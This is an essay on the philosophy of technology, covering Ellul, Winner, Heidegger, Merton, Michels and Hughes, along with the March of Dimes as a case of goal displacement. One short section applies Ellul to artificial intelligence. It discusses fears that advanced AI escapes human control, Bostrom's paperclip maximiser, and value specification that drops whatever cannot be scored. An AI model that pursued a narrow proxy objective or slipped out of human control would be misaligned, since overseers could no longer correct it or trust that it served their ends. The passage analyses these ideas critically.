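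People have always had methods. Somebody who climbs a tree and picks the ripe fruit with as little effort as possible performs what Ellul calls a technical operation. The technical phenomenon, which he thinks is modern, begins when people consciously compare methods to find the single best one. In his example, a smith in Bechuanaland arrived at the form of the African sword without calculating anything, and the ethnologist André Leroi-Gourhan later used modern knowledge of weaponry to tabulate the efficiency of Zulu weapons. Once specialists can rank methods this way, Ellul thinks, they extend the ranking to activities that people used to leave to habit or instinct.

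### The six characteristics

Ellul passes quickly over two characteristics of modern technique that he considers obvious, its rationality and its artificiality, and describes six others at length.

He calls the first automatism. When engineers have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. Rivals then have to follow. If one party uses scientific propaganda, its opponents must answer with propaganda or lose. Ellul admits that capitalists often interfered with this process, for instance by buying the patents on new machines and not using them, and he agrees with Marx that automatism would crush capitalism because of this interference. But capitalism outlasted the Soviet Union, whose defenders boasted that it adopted all technical progress. That is some evidence that owners and officials have more say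 over which methods survive than Ellul allows.

Self-augmentation means that technique grows without anyone planning it. In Ellul's example, householders installed kitchen waste-disposal units to save work, the waste polluted the rivers, and engineers then had to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. He states as laws that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it tends to advance geometrically because techniques combine with one another.

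Some arithmetic supports the second law. With n techniques there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs. For example, 10 techniques give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. But a pair produces nothing until somebody tries it, and a country that can afford 50 trials a year will make 50, whether it has 190 pairs to choose from or 19,000. The arithmetic explains why inventors seldom run out of things to try, but not who pays them to try, or why.

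Monism is the claim that all techniques form one whole, so people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad. Ellul argues, for example, that the police need to know about everybody to be sure of catching criminals. He cites files that the Paris police described in 1951, which recorded anyone they had ever suspected, even if no legal proceedings followed. *Ellul and Technique*, published on a website devoted to his work, draws the moral conclusion that learning to use a single technique rightly matters little, because we can interpret each technique only as part of the whole.

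Another of Ellul's examples fails. He says that researchers had to build the atomic bomb before they could develop atomic power, because industrial use poses all the bomb's problems and more. But Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb, and Canada went on to develop power reactors without ever building a bomb. Wartime funding better explains why the bomb came first, and Ellul himself calls state action the deciding factor.

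Ellul's claim that techniques are necessarily linked is a historical one about how they came to form a whole. At each step, a bottleneck gave someone a reason to invent something. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use more yarn than spinners could supply. Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, so Cartwright built a power loom. Larger output required new methods of finance and transport. Factories drew crowds into cities, which needed planners and, Ellul adds, mass amusements to make life there bearable.

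Universalism is both geographical and qualitative. The same methods spread from country to country. When France built the oil port of Lavera, for example, its engineers had to meet the international requirements for tankers of more than 30,000 tons. Without such a port, small boats had to ferry the oil ashore, which added about three dollars to the cost of each ton. Methods also spread from one area of life to another and give strangers a common language. A surgical team that knows an operation can perform it almost without speaking.

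The last characteristic is autonomy. Ellul starts from the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who treated the industrial plant as a closed organism and an end in itself, so that what it made and why fell outside the problem of running it. Ellul extends this to technique as a whole, which he considers independent of politics, economics and morality, though not of physical and biological laws. When bakers mechanised their work, dough proved hard to handle by machine. They tried to change the bread, and in the end, on the account Ellul takes from the historian Siegfried Giedion, mechanisation succeeded only because people's taste changed. (Langdon Winner later gave such adjustments of ends to means the name "reverse adaptation".)

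### From powerful means to unexamined ends

Ellul doesn't set out his central argument as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Methods become very numerous and very effective.
2. People put their effort into improving them, and take the ends as known.
3. With the ends no longer under discussion, the only question left is which method is most efficient.
4. Calculation gives everyone the same answer to that question.
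5. So the person who seems to choose a method only records which one scored best.

Ellul calls such a person "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques", whose job a machine could do just as well.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the last chapter of the book, Ellul claims that the aims of technology were clear enough a century and a half earlier but that people have since lost sight of them. Comfort used to be one of these aims, yet the scientists at Los Alamos had to live in isolation in the desert because their experiments were dangerous. He also reports that technicians are disconcerted when anybody asks why they work with such devotion. They mention the happiness of the human race, but he thinks this is a commonplace and that they really regard technique as sacred. If he is right, they have come to value it for its own sake, but this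 is only his impression, since he offers no interviews or surveys. Max Horkheimer had already made a similar complaint about modern reason in general.

Ellul's pages on jet pilots come closest to describing welfare as a constraint. Doctors spun the pilots in centrifuges until they blacked out, to find how much acceleration they could tolerate. One test pilot gave up flying because his wife wept with joy each time he came home, which made him think about accidents. The people who ran such programmes needed a pilot who stayed conscious and calm. According to Ellul, any happiness beyond that had no value to them, and a happy marriage could even be a disadvantage.

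It is less clear whether Ellul thinks technique is an end in itself. His translator, John Wilkinson, describes it that way, and Robert Merton writes in his introduction to the English edition that technique turns means into ends. Ellul himself writes that technique "pursues no end, professed or unprofessed" and develops by causes alone. Some pages later, he writes that every technical means conceals a "finality" that prevails over whatever end its user had in mind. The two statements are consistent only if a finality is a built-in tendency, closer to a function than to a goal. A speed bump, for example, tends to slow all drivers, including those who campaigned for it.

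### The critics at Santa Barbara

In March 1962, the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a week-long conference in Santa Barbara, California, where some two dozen experts discussed technology and its significance for human affairs. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) describes the reception of Ellul's paper, which presented the technical complex as having taken on a life of its own. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, offered little criticism. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the paper but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

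The complaint is fair about Ellul's prose, in which technique demands, refuses and tolerates, but his considered view was more modest. Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, compares the modern factory, with its continuous flow of materials and single control room, to a body with a brain. He warns that this is only a simile, that the structure is not alive in any way, and that it cannot function without trained people who are willing to work. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, also considers it rhetorical to say that technique acts, and tries to restate such claims in terms of people performing technical operations.

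That rewriting weakens Ellul's argument. "Technique requires calm pilots" sounds like a law of nature. When the sentence becomes "The air force selects calm pilots", we can ask why the air force wants them, and the answer (presumably to win wars) is an end that somebody has. Ong's objection, which may look like a point about style, leads directly to the more serious difficulty with the argument.

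### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is the ratio of output to input, so nobody can calculate it until someone has specified both. Suppose the electricity company can build either of two plants, each producing 100 units of current a day. Plant A needs 40 tons of coal and 20 workers, and plant B needs 50 tons and 10 workers. Per ton of coal, A produces 2.5 units and B produces 2. Per worker, A produces 5 and B produces 10. A is therefore more efficient with coal and B with labour, and no further measurement will show which is the "one best way".

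The company can use prices to compare the plants. If a ton of coal costs c and a day's labour costs w, plant A costs 40c + 20w a day and plant B costs 50c + 10w, so A is cheaper whenever w is less than c. But then the decision depends on wages, coal prices and the company's wish to keep its costs down. Smoke doesn't affect the decision unless somebody charges for it. The comparison with 3 and 4 holds only after people have decided what to count and how much weight to give each thing, and Ellul says they no longer make that decision.

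Some of Ellul's readers avoid the difficulty by naming the end that technique serves. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter in the book *Technique and Control*, describes technique as the most efficient method of attaining organisational goals. This is coherent, but it makes technique depend on whatever goals organisations have, which Ellul could not easily accept. He rejected the economist Jean Fourastié's definition of technical progress as more production from a fixed quantity of labour or raw material, because warplanes, surgery and sport have little to do with production. His objection is reasonable, but Fourastié's definition at least specified the output.

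Ellul's last chapter suggests a better reply, which is that people do name an output, but one they can count. He considers planners who want to bring technique back under human purposes, and argues that they would have to state those purposes numerically before they could compare them with the available means. Anything that cannot be treated mathematically then stops being a possible end and belongs, he says, to "the sphere of dreams". A town that set out to maximise welfare would soon be maximising calories, floor space and kilowatt-hours. Friendship and quiet would drop out of the calculation, even though nobody had decided that they mattered less.

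This is the most useful idea in Ellul's argument, because it describes how an organisation could stop pursuing welfare while everyone in it still believed in welfare. But it does not make the choice of ends automatic. The company can count coal, labour and smoke, but it must still decide how to rank them. What can be counted also changes. Ellul notes that managers could do little with the statement that a worker was tired, but could take account of fatigue once biochemists had learned to measure it. Better measurement can therefore bring part of welfare back into the calculation. These objections leave a weaker thesis than Ellul's, which is that people choose a measure early, often because it is convenient, and seldom ask afterwards whether it was the right one.

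### Technologies that people have refused

Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible looks easy to refute. Austria had completed a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when voters narrowly decided in 1978 that it should not open, and it has never run.

Ellul has several answers. His law covers the whole ensemble of techniques and allows for obstacles and retreats in any particular one. He also holds that whenever people reject a technique they judge to be bad, they apply a new one in its place and judge that by its efficiency. Austria did get its electricity from other sources. When American regulators banned most uses of DDT in 1972, farmers turned to other insecticides. (Ellul had already described the evidence that DDT could harm calves and children.)

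If every replacement confirms the law, however, a people could refute it only by giving up a method without replacing it, which rarely happens because people still want light and food. A fairer test is whether they chose the replacement for its efficiency alone. The Austrians had already paid for their plant. Some voted against it because they feared an accident, and others because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied his political future to the result. Ellul maintains that when a state intervenes in a technical matter for non-technical reasons, the effect is negative or nil. The Austrian vote left a power station idle. Fear of accidents could itself be called a technical calculation, but if every reason counts as technical, automatism no longer excludes anything. Towns that now refuse data centres raise the same question.

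Ellul's other answer, in his foreword to the English edition, concedes much more. He denies that he is a fatalist and says he is describing a probable development. A general war could prevent it, God could intervene, or enough people could recognize the threat and decide to change course. He thought people had made such a choice before, since on his account the Greeks deliberately rejected technique. If so, technique is autonomous only as long as people go along with it. A philosopher who holds that only people have ends could easily accept that.

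### Heidegger and the river

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published his essay "The Question Concerning Technology" in 1954, the same year as Ellul's book. The two are often mentioned together, but Heidegger, unlike Ellul, asked how things appear to people in a technological age.

Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the two banks for centuries and left the river as it was. The power station, he says, reverses this relation, because it makes the river appear as a supplier of water power. He calls things that appear in this way "standing-reserve" (*Bestand*), meaning stock on call for further use. The current is on call for the grid, the grid for the factories, and an airliner on the runway for its passengers. "Enframing" (*Gestell*) is his name for the way of revealing things that makes everything appear as standing-reserve.

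This view does not require machines to have goals. Heidegger insists that the essence of technology is nothing technological. For example, an engineer walks up an untouched gorge and sees 200 megawatts going to waste. The water already appears to her as standing-reserve, Heidegger's term for stock kept ready for use, although there is no machine in the gorge. Heidegger says that people do not control this way of revealing things, but he does not say that machines do. People can even become part of this stock. His forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now has him at its disposal, because papermakers need cellulose and publishers need paper.

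For the same reason, Heidegger's account doesn't quite support the claim that a technological system has become an end in itself. If everything appears as stock for some further use, then the power station does too, and nobody pursues anything for its own sake. He would probably say that the electricity company's directors no longer ask what the current is for. They would value the townspeople's health because it keeps a workforce available, which is one way welfare could become something a system needs to keep running.

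It is hard to know what would count against Heidegger's view. He anticipates the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and replies that it is one only as an object on call for tour groups sent by the holiday industry. That may be true for the tour groups, but hardly for a man who fishes from the bank every Sunday. Heidegger also contrasts modern technology too sharply with older technology. He says that a windmill does not unlock energy in order to store it, but millers dammed streams to store water in millponds for centuries before anyone generated electricity. His essay describes an attitude that many readers recognise in themselves, but showing that it governs a whole age would take a kind of evidence he did not think relevant.

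### Ellul without an essence of technique

In *In and Out of Control*, the philosopher David Roden groups Ellul and Heidegger together as "substantivists". Both reject the instrumentalist view that we can evaluate only the ends people use technologies for. But Roden reads Ellul's account as naturalistic, because it explains how technique displaces other values in terms of social conditions and makes no claims about ways of relating to Being. Ellul's history of technique is also naturalistic. Heystee points out that Ellul traces modern technique to five conditions that happened to coincide around the end of the eighteenth century, including population growth and a society flexible enough to change, whereas Heidegger presents it as the outcome of a very long destiny.

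Roden separates Ellul's claim that the essence of technique is efficiency from his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Roden argues that the two are incompatible, because techniques can augment themselves only if people can replicate them in different contexts of use. A monastery, a slave trader and a hospital can all use double-entry bookkeeping, for example, but each will judge by its own aims whether the method works well, so they have no common standard of efficiency. To explain how techniques can be replicated, Roden borrows Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, roughly the capacity of a sign to work again in contexts that its author never foresaw. He also looks for the specific mechanisms by which people copy each technique.

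The revised theory keeps Ellul's claim that technical processes may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, but Roden sees no grounds for adding that they prescribe a particular set of values. This avoids the objection about outputs, since the theory no longer needs a single standard of efficiency, but it also drops the claim that made Ellul's theory alarming. A process that nobody controls might spread vaccination as readily as police files. Showing that such a process reduces welfare to a constraint would require examining how copying works in the particular case, as with the tariff rule that spread from town to town because the companies that had it grew. I find this the most defensible version of the view, although it supports much less than Ellul wanted to conclude.

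### An application to artificial intelligence

Heystee applies Ellul's original theory to artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and organisations such as the Center for AI Safety warn that an advanced AI might escape human control. Heystee defines "out of control" as acting against human interests or purposes, with no obvious possibility of being brought back into line with them. He argues that this has already happened, because a society organised for maximum efficiency meets the definition.

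The comparison is mainly an illustration. It assumes Ellul's premise that modern society is organised for efficiency and not for human ends, so it won't persuade a reader who doubts that premise. It also shows the gap in Ellul's argument. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. The machine's aim specifies what to produce, but a society that aimed only at efficiency would have no definite output until someone chose one.

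Ellul's point about measurement applies more directly to Bostrom's remedy, which is to program advanced AI with human values. Programmers who tried to do this by training a system towards a numerical score would first have to express those values in a form a computer could score and, like Ellul's planners, would be tempted to leave out whatever they could not count.

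## The view that large systems replace the purposes they were built for

Ellul's theory covers every rational method in a civilisation, which makes it hard to test. In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) made a narrower claim about very large systems such as power networks and the aerospace industry. He accepted that people build these systems for purposes they have chosen, but argued that those who run them often come to find the original purpose inconvenient and then work to change it. He called this "reverse adaptation" and thought it happens in individuals too.

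### How means change what people want

Work in a technical system requires speed, accuracy and high output. Winner argues that people who spend their days meeting these standards start to apply them to everything else. His example is the speed-reading course, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had read, but anyone counting words per minute would treat the walk as lost time. Speed is useful to a clerk with 200 letters to answer, but someone who reads poems quickly for its own sake has turned a means into an end.

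Winner gives two explanations for the spread of these standards. One is psychological and comes from Kenneth Keniston's studies of alienated young people. Keniston thought that American society demands so much problem-solving and self-control that these capacities come to dominate the whole personality, at the expense of play, fantasy and rest. But he studied an unusual group, and plenty of people keep work separate from the rest of life. A surgeon who works fast all week, for example, may spend Sunday growing vegetables that would cost less in a shop. The other explanation is about how organisations set up decisions. A committee choosing between two routes for a motorway can compare costs and travel times, but nobody on it has occasion to ask whether the town needs more traffic. This explanation is easier to check because committees keep minutes.

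Reverse adaptation also turns general needs into needs for particular devices. The wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and the wish to talk to distant friends becomes a wish for telephone service. Anyone who wants the device also has to want the network behind it, so Winner says that he votes for Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, whenever he switches on his typewriter. The vote is a weak one because it shows that he wants electricity now, at the present price, but not whether he would prefer a smaller network, which nobody has offered him.

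### Measures that replace what they measure

The people who run a system need to know how well it is working, but any measure they choose will leave something out. Winner's example is the multiple-choice College Board test that American universities used for admissions. Pupils commonly spent much of their last school year practising for it. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it.

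A measure can be accurate until people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Suppose that a pupil's education is worth r × w, where r and w are the weekly hours of reading and writing lessons, and that a test measures only r. At first, schools divide their time equally between the two. A school with 10 hours of lessons scores 5 and gives an education worth 25, while a school with 12 hours scores 6 and gives one worth 36, so the test ranks them correctly. Then the authorities begin to reward high scores, and the first school switches to 8 hours of reading and 2 of writing. Its score rises to 8, above the second school's 6, while the value of the education it gives falls to 16.

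The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. Correcting a measure may just give people something new to practise. For example, the College Board added an essay to the SAT in 2005, and Les Perelman of MIT then found that graders gave longer essays higher marks and largely ignored factual errors. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most pupils in 2021.

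### Why managers might want to control a system's purpose

Winner's argument about whole systems starts from their size. It has roughly these steps:

1. Advanced systems are large, and their parts depend on one another and on other systems.
2. The failure of one part, or of an outside supplier, can therefore stop the whole system.
3. Managers respond by extending their control over whatever the system depends on, and by planning years ahead.
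4. The system also depends on the purposes that voters and customers set for it, and they may change their minds.
5. Managers therefore have a reason to control those purposes as well.

Winner adds that in some cases the original end "may turn out to be a restraint upon the system's ability to grow". Suppose the town founded its electricity company to keep houses warm at low cost, and half the plant would now be enough if the houses were insulated. If the townspeople hold the company to its purpose, it has to shrink. The directors can accept that, or they can keep up demand for electricity by persuading the townspeople that they really want all-electric kitchens.

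The argument identifies a motive for the directors, but it does not show that they will act on it. The company could cope with uncertainty in other ways, such as building several small plants instead of one big one, keeping some capacity in reserve, or buying power from its neighbours when demand rises. Advertising and lobbying also cost money and may fail. We should expect managers to try to change a purpose when that costs less than adapting to it. Whether it does depends on how much they have already built and how easily they can influence the people who set the purpose.

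### Five patterns of behaviour

Winner describes five ways this happens, and the first concerns markets. Economists expect customers to discipline companies by buying elsewhere. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner lists three methods large firms use to avoid this discipline. They buy up their suppliers or sales outlets, use their size to dictate terms to smaller firms, and sign long contracts, preferably with the state, that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel.

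Firms can also gain control over their regulators. Railways, oil companies and public utilities have often dominated the agencies meant to supervise them, and Winner says nobody is surprised when Standard Oil spends millions to fight pollution laws. His best examples are public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, that can largely write their own instructions.

Some organisations achieve their purpose and then look for another. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, voyages to Mars and Venus, colonies in space, and a short-runway aircraft that might fly business travellers from the edge of San Francisco to Lake Tahoe. Winner thinks that one argument lay behind all these proposals, namely that the country should not break up such a capable team. Military aircraft had similar support. The aerospace firms needed contracts and cities such as Seattle needed the firms,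 so politicians concluded that the nation needed the aircraft. (The jobs in Seattle were part of people's welfare too, so this case is partly a conflict between the welfare of some people and that of others.)

A company can also create demand for what it already makes. Winner accepts that people really feel the resulting needs, such as the need for an automatic garage door. But he argues that these needs are not independent of the company that advertised the product, so they are poor evidence that the company serves a purpose set by somebody else. He also accepts the objection that people's wants have always depended on what their society had to offer, but replies that no earlier society stimulated wants so deliberately.

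Finally, managers whose system has stopped growing can announce a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage. Military planners report a "gap" in the very field where they want new weapons, and planners in two rival countries can each justify expansion by pointing to the other. A shortage may be real, but the organisation that announces it often has nearly all the information about it, and outsiders can't easily ask about alternatives. Winner was writing during the energy crisis of the 1970s, when power companies spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning that electricity was running short. He called this "double reverse adaptation".

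These examples are good evidence that managers try to change the purposes of their systems, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Congress stopped funding one of Winner's examples, the American supersonic airliner, in 1971. In 1975 it voted to close the only site the army had completed for another, the anti-ballistic missile system. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975. When demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had forecast, they cancelled about a hundred nuclear reactors. General Motors lost customers to Japanese firms for decades and went bankrupt in 2009. Given this record, Winner goes too far when he suggests that if a system is important to society and needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its value.

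### What Winner denies

Winner rejects the picture of machines running by themselves that his book's title suggests. He writes that nobody has claimed that technology has lost all connection with human wants and decisions. In his account, people are present at every stage, but their relation to the technology is not always the one we expect when we think of it as a tool. When he writes that a system "seeks" a mission or "discovers" a crisis, he means the behaviour of a large aggregate of machines and people. His claim is about organisations and does not imply that the grid itself wants anything.

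He claims only that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems spread, not that the five patterns are universal or that reverse adaptation is always wrong. He mentions one possible test but did not carry it out, which is to estimate how much of the federal budget or consumer spending goes to reverse-adapted purposes and how much to purposes people chose independently. This would be difficult, since a researcher would have to decide for each new bomber or kitchen appliance whether people would have wanted it without its makers' efforts.

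Winner also disagrees with Ellul about whether power will be centralized. Ellul expected the state to bring all large systems under a single plan. Winner thinks that managers who have learned to control their markets and regulators would resist such a plan, so power is more likely to remain divided among the systems. He expects whoever is in charge, including socialists, to make much the same decisions, because they all have to keep the electricity on. This is plausible for decisions about maintenance but less so for decisions about growth, since a government can keep the electricity on without encouraging people to use more of it.

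### How officials come to serve the rules

Winner says more about what managers do than about how they lose sight of the original purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton gives one explanation in a 1940 essay, included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An office can deal with thousands of cases only if its staff follow the rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Their loyalty then shifts from the aims of the office to the rules themselves. When a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, the staff apply the rules anyway, and the discipline that usually makes the office efficient makes it fail in that case.

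Merton called this the displacement of goals. Pensions and promotion by seniority make it worse because they reward caution. Pride in a craft also makes it worse, and Merton thought it might matter more than self-interest. He notes that even pickpockets take pride in mastering a difficult and risky way of picking a trouser pocket.

Merton's main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials decided he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship with an American expedition to an area that Americans had explored and occupied. The case is less clear than Merton suggests. The officials said they could not treat the area as American soil without interfering in an international question, and it is reasonable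 for a naturalisation office to leave territorial claims to diplomats. Congress later gave Balchen citizenship by a special act, so people outside the office could still act on the rule's purpose when the office did not.

Merton's explanation also doesn't predict growth, because an official devoted to procedure may obstruct a new power station as readily as an application for citizenship. His explanation shows how people stop thinking about a purpose, but not why expansion takes its place.

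### Why party officials protect the party

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels supplied part of the answer in *Political Parties* (1911), his study of European socialist parties. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, begins with the claim that democracy is inconceivable without organisation. Workers need an organisation to press their demands. But a large organisation needs full-time officials, who acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack. Before long the officials lead and the members follow, a pattern Michels called the "iron law of oligarchy".

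Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party, in which he was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party gave some workers a better-paid career as professional politicians, and they typically ceased to be working class. These officials stood to lose a great deal if the state banned the party, and to gain when it recruited more members and hired more staff. According to Surf Wiki's article on the book, Michels observed that the officials favoured expanding the organisation, and that this expansion overshadowed the party's political programme.

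Minority rule differs from displacement, however, because a small group may run an organisation and still pursue its original aims. *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article by Banton and Sills, reports several replies to Michels. Seymour Martin Lipset concluded that most unions cannot be democratic most of the time, but that even a dictatorial union usually protects its members better than no union would. Alvin Gouldner objected that the tendencies that weaken democratic rule are just as likely to weaken authoritarian rule. The German party provides evidence on both sides. Its deputies voted for war credits in August 1914, partly because they feared that the state would suppress the party if they refused. In November 1918, a government it led gave women the vote and introduced the eight-hour day, both of which the party had demanded for decades.

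### Technological momentum and German petrol

The historian Thomas Hughes added machinery and technical skills to the explanation. In a 1969 article on hydrogenation in Germany, he used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of an established technology to keep developing in the same direction. Before the First World War, German chemists had learned to combine hydrogen with nitrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which was used for fertiliser and later for explosives. When the war ended, the industry had large plants and many engineers expert in high-pressure chemistry. The engineers looked for other uses for this chemistry and began making methanol in 1923. From 1927, the chemical company IG Farben made petrol by adding hydrogen to coal at its Leuna works.

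IG Farben had expected oil to become scarce and expensive. Instead, new discoveries and the Depression brought the price down, and petrol from Leuna cost far more than imported petrol. In December 1933, the company signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed it a price and a market in return for higher output. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to hydrogenation helps to explain why it signed.

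Ordinary accounting explains some of this persistence. Suppose that a litre of petrol from a new plant costs 10 pfennigs, of which 6 pay for building the plant and 4 for running it. If the price falls to 5, nobody would build such a plant, but a company that already has one will keep it running, because each litre sells for more than the 4 pfennigs it takes to produce. So long as the price stays between 4 and 10, directors who care only about profit and directors who value hydrogenation for its own sake will both keep the old plant open. They will disagree about building a second one, unless the state promises a higher price. The German government wanted fuel for rearmament and did promise one, so profit alone could explain even IG Farben's expansion. The expansion does show how existing plant and skills made one way of supplying fuel readily available to a government that wanted it.

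In later work, Hughes argued that momentum depends on a system's age and size. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires staff, suppliers and investors who assume it will continue, along with laws written on the same assumption, and it begins to shape society. This fits the five patterns, because a small new company has neither the money nor the allies to change what the public wants from it.

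### What the polio foundation did after the vaccine

Organisations rarely complete their task, but when one does, we can see whether it can continue without its original purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and his former law partner Basil O'Connor ran it. It raised money in very small gifts from millions of people. According to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, by 1954 the foundation received nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than heart disease, cancer or tuberculosis.

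*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008) reconstructs what happened next from the foundation's archives. Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine in 1951 with a grant from the foundation. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete, and he hired Melvin Glasser to plan for the future. Glasser commissioned a Gallup survey of 2,000 Americans, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 leaders of local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. They found strong support for the foundation and thought it could probably take on other diseases if it kept its volunteers and local structure.

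Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new programme. An essential one was that the health problem should threaten people of every class and region, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from many donors. He found 16 areas of urgent need and reduced them to four: old age, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. The leaders rejected old age partly because they thought it would not interest the chapters. They rejected mental health because the foundation could apply little of its existing research to it, the subject carried a stigma, and it was hard to see what volunteers would do. Yet the campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that O'Connor called mental health the greatest single problem facing the American people when he announced the success of the vaccine in 1955.

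The foundation announced its new programme, covering arthritis, birth defects and viral diseases other than polio, in 1958. Public donations had been falling since the vaccine succeeded. By 1959, chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for such care, but ended the payments in 1960. In 1964 the foundation handed its arthritis programme to a reorganised Arthritis Foundation, and from 1965 it concentrated on birth defects. Donations rose that year for the first time in a decade, but did not return to their 1954 level of over $64 million until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation.

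Sills studied the foundation while it was making these plans. *The Volunteers*, a review of his 1957 book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, says that the study dealt mainly with the local organisations and their volunteers. Sills predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully to losing its original goal, because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose organisation. Eleven years later, in the encyclopedia article, he wrote that events had proved him right. The foundation had survived, but his summary leaves out the lost donations, the unpaid hospitals and the volunteers who left. His research also had the support of Gallup's institute and the Columbia bureau, which the foundation had hired to help it plan for a future without polio.

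### Displacement or useful adaptation

The foundation shows both why Winner's pattern is worrying and why it may be harmless. Its leaders chose a new disease partly to suit their fundraising methods, and O'Connor said it would be a "criminal disservice" to break up such an experienced organisation. NASA's defenders said much the same of the aerospace team. But a network of volunteers and researchers takes years to build, and children with birth defects needed help. The sociologist Peter Blau called this kind of change the "succession of goals", and Banton and Sills point out that the new goals may be better than the old.

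A related objection is that organisations usually have to serve somebody in order to survive. When Americans lost interest in the foundation's programme, they stopped giving, and its leaders had to find one that donors thought worthwhile. The objection is a good one where people can withhold their money. Merton noted that a dissatisfied customer of a private firm can go to a competitor, while someone who needs a public office usually has no alternative. A power company with a monopoly, a friendly regulator and a large advertising budget can survive while serving people much less well than it could. So the polio foundation's survival is some evidence that it was useful, but the survival of such a company is much weaker evidence.

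Survival and growth alone do not show whether an organisation has adapted its purpose or displaced it, since we would expect both in either case. Banton and Sills compare four other associations, and count the YMCA and the American Red Cross as successes largely because they kept or increased their size and influence. The Townsend Organization, one of the two failures they describe, is more informative. It campaigned for national pensions during the Depression. When the Depression ended and private pensions spread, it turned to providing recreation for old people and selling goods to keep itself going. If an organisation sells goods mainly to fund its own survival, its purpose has been displaced, whether or not it survives.

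Records of how the leaders decided are better evidence. They can show whether the leaders started with a need and asked who could best meet it, or started with their own staff and plant and asked what would keep them busy. The foundation did some of each. Its experience with viruses was a reason to think it would do useful research, whereas its dependence on small gifts was mainly a reason to choose a popular disease. It also matters whether the leaders seriously considered closing down, and whether they would hand over work somebody else could do better. O'Connor's decision to give up arthritis counts in his favour, although he made it when the foundation was short of money.

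Another kind of evidence is what leaders cut when they can't pay for everything. While O'Connor was ending payments for the care of polio patients, he committed the foundation to helping build and run the Salk Institute, a research centre in California. He may have cared more about the foundation's prestige than about the people it had promised to help, or he may have expected research to help more people in the end. If he expected research to help more people, we would want to know what results would have changed his mind.

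The most direct evidence is how the people the organisation was meant to help fared, compared with how they would have fared if the money and staff had gone elsewhere. Baghdady and Maddock report that by 2007 the foundation, now called the March of Dimes, had over 3 million volunteers and revenues of more than $244 million. An organisation that prevented no birth defects could have had as many volunteers and as much revenue. The intensive-care units for premature babies that the foundation began to promote in 1976 are better evidence, because a child who survives there benefits whatever happens to the foundation.

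## The view that modern reason no longer judges ends

When the naturalisation office refused Bernt Balchen, members of Congress still understood the purpose of the residence rule and made an exception. In *Eclipse of Reason*, the German philosopher Max Horkheimer (1947) doubted that modern societies could correct themselves like this on any large question. He argued that people had become very good at finding means but had lost any rational way to judge the ends those means served. If he was right, a resident who complains that the electricity company has stopped serving the town and a director who defends its growth can only state their preferences.

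Writers in this tradition call the reasoning that remains "instrumental reason". People use it to find the best means to given ends, but not to judge the ends. The idea draws heavily on the sociologist Max Weber, although Horkheimer thought Weber contributed to the problem.

### Weber on goals and values

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber distinguished two kinds of rational action. A person acts goal-rationally (*zweckrational*) when she weighs what she wants against the means, the side effects and the other things she wants. She acts value-rationally (*wertrational*) when she does something because she believes it right, beautiful or holy in itself, whatever its chances of success. A merchant who drops an unprofitable line of goods acts goal-rationally, and a captain who stays on a sinking ship out of honour acts value-rationally.

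Bad consequences can count against a goal-rational action but not against a value-rational one. This is different from the contrast between choosing means and choosing ends, because goal-rational action includes weighing ends against one another, and a pilgrim whose action is value-rational may still plan her route carefully. Weber remarked that value-rational conduct always looks irrational from the goal-rational standpoint, and more so the more absolute the value is.

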